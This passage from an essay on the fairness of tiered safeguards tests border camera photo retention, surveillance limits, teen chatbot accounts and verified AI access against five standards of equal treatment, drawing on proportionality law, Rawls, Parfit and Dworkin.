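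- Human review before a system's output leads to serious consequences, by someone with the power to overrule it. Officers who treat a face match as stronger evidence than a birth certificate would break this rule.
- A deletion date that fits the purpose of collecting the data, such as the roughly three years for which the EU keeps records of visitors who leave on time.
- Appeal to someone independent. CERD's *General recommendation 30 on discrimination against non-citizens* (2005), from the UN committee on racial discrimination, calls for noncitizens to have effective legal remedies, including the right to challenge an expulsion order.

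The judges in the bank's case did not require notice where a warning would be impractical or would defeat the purpose. That exception covers most secret surveillance, so independent oversight would have to replace notice, as Germany's constitutional court required.

A minimum that required only notice, review and deletion would be too weak, because the present border camera system would meet it. The agency puts up signs, its staff check failed matches by hand, and it sets a deletion date, though one 75 years away. The minimum should therefore require a deletion date that fits a purpose. Even a demanding minimum leaves room for large differences above it. For example, a government could promise everyone an appeal within a year and citizens an appeal within an hour, but only the one-hour appeal would help someone about to miss a flight.

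### Equal remaining risk

On another view, people should face equal risk with safeguards in place. Two groups with identical safeguards can still face very different dangers, and people have good reason to care more about the harm they face than about the wording of a policy.

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 2 in every 10,000 adult users a year, and 10 in every 10,000 teenagers. A filter that halves both risks lowers these rates to 1 and 5, so teenagers still face five times the risk. Lowering the teenagers' rate to 1 as well would require cutting their original risk by 90%. The next table applies these invented rates to 900,000 adults and 100,000 teenagers.

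| Arrangement | Adults harmed | Teenagers harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 180 | 100 | 280 |
| The same filter for everyone | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Extra protection for teenagers, so both groups face 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Weaker protection for adults, so both groups face 5 in 10,000 | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The last two rows meet the standard equally well, even though the company in the last row harms 360 more adults than it would with the ordinary filter and helps no teenagers.

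Efforts to make software fair can make it worse for some people, even though no company would set out to do that. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on data about income and credit. The toolkits narrowed the gap between men and women partly by improving results for the group that was doing worse and partly by worsening results for the other. They also cite research on image recognition, where most fairness methods reduced the average share of true cases the software found in every group. In medical screening, that would mean missing more illness in every group to bring the rates closer together.

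Fairness reports tend to give only the size of the gap between groups, so developers often don't notice when the gap shrinks because one group's results got worse. If NIST published only the difference between face matchers' error rates for West Africans and East Europeans, a company could improve its score by making more mistakes with East Europeans. Publishing each group's error rate would reveal this.

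The standard can also lead a company to overprotect teenagers. Cutting their risk from 5 to 1 might require shutting them out of the product, and a measure of harm doesn't include the useful help they would lose. The company's money is also limited. Suppose it can afford only one more improvement after the filter. It can cut teenagers' risk from 5 to 4, which spares 10 teenagers, or adults' risk from 1 to 0.8, which spares 18 adults. Equal remaining risk favours the first option, though the second spares more people.

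Parfit discusses a similar choice from Nagel. A parent can move to a city where their disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where their healthy child would gain more than the disabled one would in the city. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child, though other considerations could outweigh that. Parfit suggests that the reason may be priority for people who are badly off, without valuing equality itself. This is a better reason for the company to choose the teenagers, because it gives no support to the last row of the table.

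### Justified difference

Another standard allows a difference if the people who impose it can give a good enough reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) describes a "presumption of equality", under which everyone gets the same share unless a relevant difference between them justifies unequal shares. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the unequal shares. A United Nations booklet on noncitizens' rights applies the same idea to citizenship, allowing distinctions only if they are exceptional and proportional to a legitimate aim.

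British judges assess proportionality in four steps, which Reed (2026) lists in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*. Lord Reed, president of the UK Supreme Court, took the steps largely from Canadian case law.

1. The aim must be important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. The measure must have a rational connection to that aim.
3. There must be no milder measure that would achieve the aim without an unacceptable loss.
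4. The harm to the people affected must not outweigh the good the measure is likely to do.

The last step is necessary because a measure can be the mildest way of achieving its aim and still be too harsh. Dworkin's double fees would fail at the third step, because the school had a milder way to raise the money.

To test a tier, one has to apply the steps both to the limit on someone's rights and to the difference between the groups, as Lord Bingham did in the Belmarsh judgment on detaining foreign terrorism suspects. At the border, requiring a photograph to track departures passes. Keeping the photograph for 75 years fails at the third step, since the EU manages with much shorter storage. Requiring one from permanent residents fails at the second, since they have no departure date.

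A teen account is easier to justify. Some 17-year-olds could cope with the adult version, but Reed explains that a general rule can be proportionate even if it produces hard cases.

The weakness of this standard is that the result depends on who applies it and how far they trust the government. In the Iranian bank's case, the judges also held, by five to four, that the Treasury had acted arbitrarily by singling out one bank that was no riskier than comparable ones. Reed set out and applied his four steps in that case, but was in the minority.

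In 2022 the British government froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen, to put pressure on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. The UK Supreme Court upheld the freeze by four to one in *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). The majority gave ministers wide latitude on foreign policy and accepted that the freeze need only make some plausible contribution to the combined effect of all the sanctions. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, saw no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's assets and putting pressure on Russia. He thought judges abdicate their responsibility when they defer to ministers on whether an interference with rights is fair.

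A border or intelligence agency can usually claim the same expertise, and it may also hold evidence that the person challenging it can't see. CERD recommends a partial remedy for civil cases about racial discrimination. Once a noncitizen has made an initial case, the defendant should have to produce evidence of an objective and reasonable justification. If agencies had to justify citizenship tiers this way, they would at least have to publish some figures on how often old photographs prove useful.

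### Accepting a rule without knowing your status

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair principles are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or other advantages. A rule that sets tiered safeguards passes this test if the people who wrote it would accept it knowing they might be in the group that is treated worse. Rules that look reasonable only to people who know they will be exempt fail the test.

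The people behind the veil can know everything except their own position. Crooked Timber's *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009) explains a similar device that Dworkin used for health care. People choose their medical cover knowing what treatments cost and how well they work, but not how likely they are to fall ill. In the same way, people choosing rules for a chatbot could know the age predictor's error rates without knowing whether they were 15, or 19 and about to lose features by mistake.

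They might still disagree about how much risk to run. Rawls thought people in this position would protect themselves against the worst outcome, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever was best on average. If the chatbot company had money for only one more improvement, Rawls's people would spend it on the teenagers and Harsanyi's on the adults.

The veil of ignorance is harder to apply across borders because it is unclear who should choose behind it. Rawls designed it for a single society, which he treated as closed. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he added a second agreement, in which representatives of whole peoples would promise to honour human rights and help societies in severe difficulty. Under that agreement, a German in Berlin has some claim against American surveillance, but only through Germany. The political theorist Charles Beitz had already argued in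 *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that individuals everywhere should choose together without knowing their nationality, since being born in a rich country is as much a matter of luck as being born with talent.

Beitz's version may lead to conclusions that people who accept border control would reject. Joseph Carens used a worldwide veil of ignorance in a 1987 article to argue that borders should generally be open, and people who choose open borders have little need for rules on how long border cameras keep photographs. But if only citizens go behind the veil, none of them has to consider that they might be a visitor.

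One approach is to ask which safeguards everyone the system acts on would choose if they didn't know their own legal status. Only the safeguards would be up for choice, so countries would still have borders and visas would still expire. For Section 702, which lets the US government target foreigners abroad, this group would be nearly everyone with an email account. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a person who didn't know their nationality would have roughly a 24 in 25 chance of being a foreigner. They might also be the victim of an attack that surveillance could prevent. They would probably allow agencies to watch particular threats, but not to collect whatever they liked about everyone else.

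### Five cases compared

The table applies the five standards to systems from earlier sections. The verdicts are judgements, and someone who weighed the evidence differently could disagree with several of them.

| Case | Identical rules | Common minimum | Equal remaining risk | Justified difference | Accepted without knowing status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border photographs | Fails | Fails on deletion | Unclear | Photograph passes, 75-year storage fails | Photograph passes, storage fails |
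| Surveillance limits for U.S. persons | Fails | Weak for people abroad | Unclear | Passes for particular threats, fails for whole populations | Passes only with real limits abroad |
| Geoblocked image generation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Teen accounts | Fails | Passes if the core protections cover adults too | Narrows the gap | Mostly passes, parental alerts doubtful | Mostly passes, parental alerts doubtful |
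| Verified access | Fails | Doubtful because appeals are weak | Passes if the checks work | Passes for cybersecurity, doubtful in biology | Passes unless ability to pay decides |

Every tier fails the identical-rules standard by definition, so that column can't help anyone choose between tiers. The other four standards often give conflicting results.

Most objections to border photographs concern storage. If equal treatment means leaving people with equal risk after safeguards are applied, it is less clear whether citizens and visitors are treated equally, because the government also holds citizens' passport photographs, which ICE's phone app can search. Deleting a citizen's airport photograph therefore protects them less than the 12-hour limit suggests, and the difference in risk between citizens and visitors may be smaller than the difference in the rules.

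Equal remaining risk is also the standard most favorable to surveillance limits for U.S. persons. A government has more power over people it can arrest, so extra limits at home might equalize the risk. The other standards give more weight to the billions of people abroad whom few limits protect.

X's geoblock on sexualised images fails every test of equal treatment because the user's location has no bearing on the harm to the person in the picture. A geoblock on what a country's own residents may read would do much better on these tests.

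The standards support different limits on teen accounts. Strict equality of risk could justify keeping teenagers off chatbots, but people choosing the rules without knowing their own age would probably want teenagers to have some access. Parental alerts are questionable because some teenagers are in danger from their parents.

Suppose identity checks make malicious users 20 times rarer among verified accounts, while looser limits let each of them do 10 times as much damage. Verified accounts would then cause half as much harm per user as ordinary ones, and the difference in safeguards would be easy to justify. Only the companies could know the real figures. An honest tester whom the company turns down without explanation would still get less than the common minimum.

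Teen accounts and verified access do best overall. In both, the status is related to the harm, and people can change groups by having a birthday, showing a document or applying again. Some limits also hold for everybody, such as the ban on extortion in every cybersecurity tier. Teen accounts have a further advantage because the person whom the company sorts is usually the one who lives with the result. With verified access, others could be harmed, such as a hospital that a dishonest tester attacks.

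The border agency could add most of these features and still keep a separate tier for visitors. It could continue to require visitors' photographs, delete them a few years after the visitors leave on time, and give permanent residents the same terms as citizens. The system would then fail only the test that requires identical rules for everyone.

### If the standards don't apply to foreigners

A defender of citizenship tiers may reply that these standards are circular, because they let a visitor complain about getting less than a citizen when the dispute is over whether a visitor can make that comparison at all. Plenty of political philosophy supports this reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the presumption of equality as applying to members of a given community who are deciding how to share goods among themselves. Parfit describes views on which people owe one another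 equal shares because they cooperate or belong to the same community. On those views, it doesn't matter how much worse off outsiders are. Parfit adds that this limit has enormous practical importance, since the greatest inequalities are between countries.

Parfit also distinguishes two kinds of justice. Comparative justice depends on how a person fares next to others, while non-comparative justice depends only on facts about that person. A defender of different safeguards can argue that comparative justice applies only among Americans, and that what a Brazilian visitor is owed doesn't depend on how Americans fare. On this view, fairness to visitors does not require identical rules, equal remaining risk, or a veil of ignorance that covers foreigners.

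The reply is most convincing where two populations have nothing to do with each other. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other's existence. Many people would see no injustice if one half were richer. But when people are in contact, Parfit notes, inequality can also put some of them in the power of others. A government that stores a visitor's facial data, or reads the email of someone in Ankara, has that kind of power over them.

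The reply also leaves the common minimum in place, because that minimum involves no comparison with citizens. The defender still has to decide what a visitor is owed and explain any omission of notice, human review, a sensible deletion date or appeal. Three of the four steps of proportionality, and most of the fourth, can also be applied without reference to citizens. The EU's shorter storage is a milder alternative, and it would show that 75 years is excessive even if American citizens were treated no better. Anyone who thinks 75 years is fair to a six-year-old on holiday has to justify it by what the government needs from that child.
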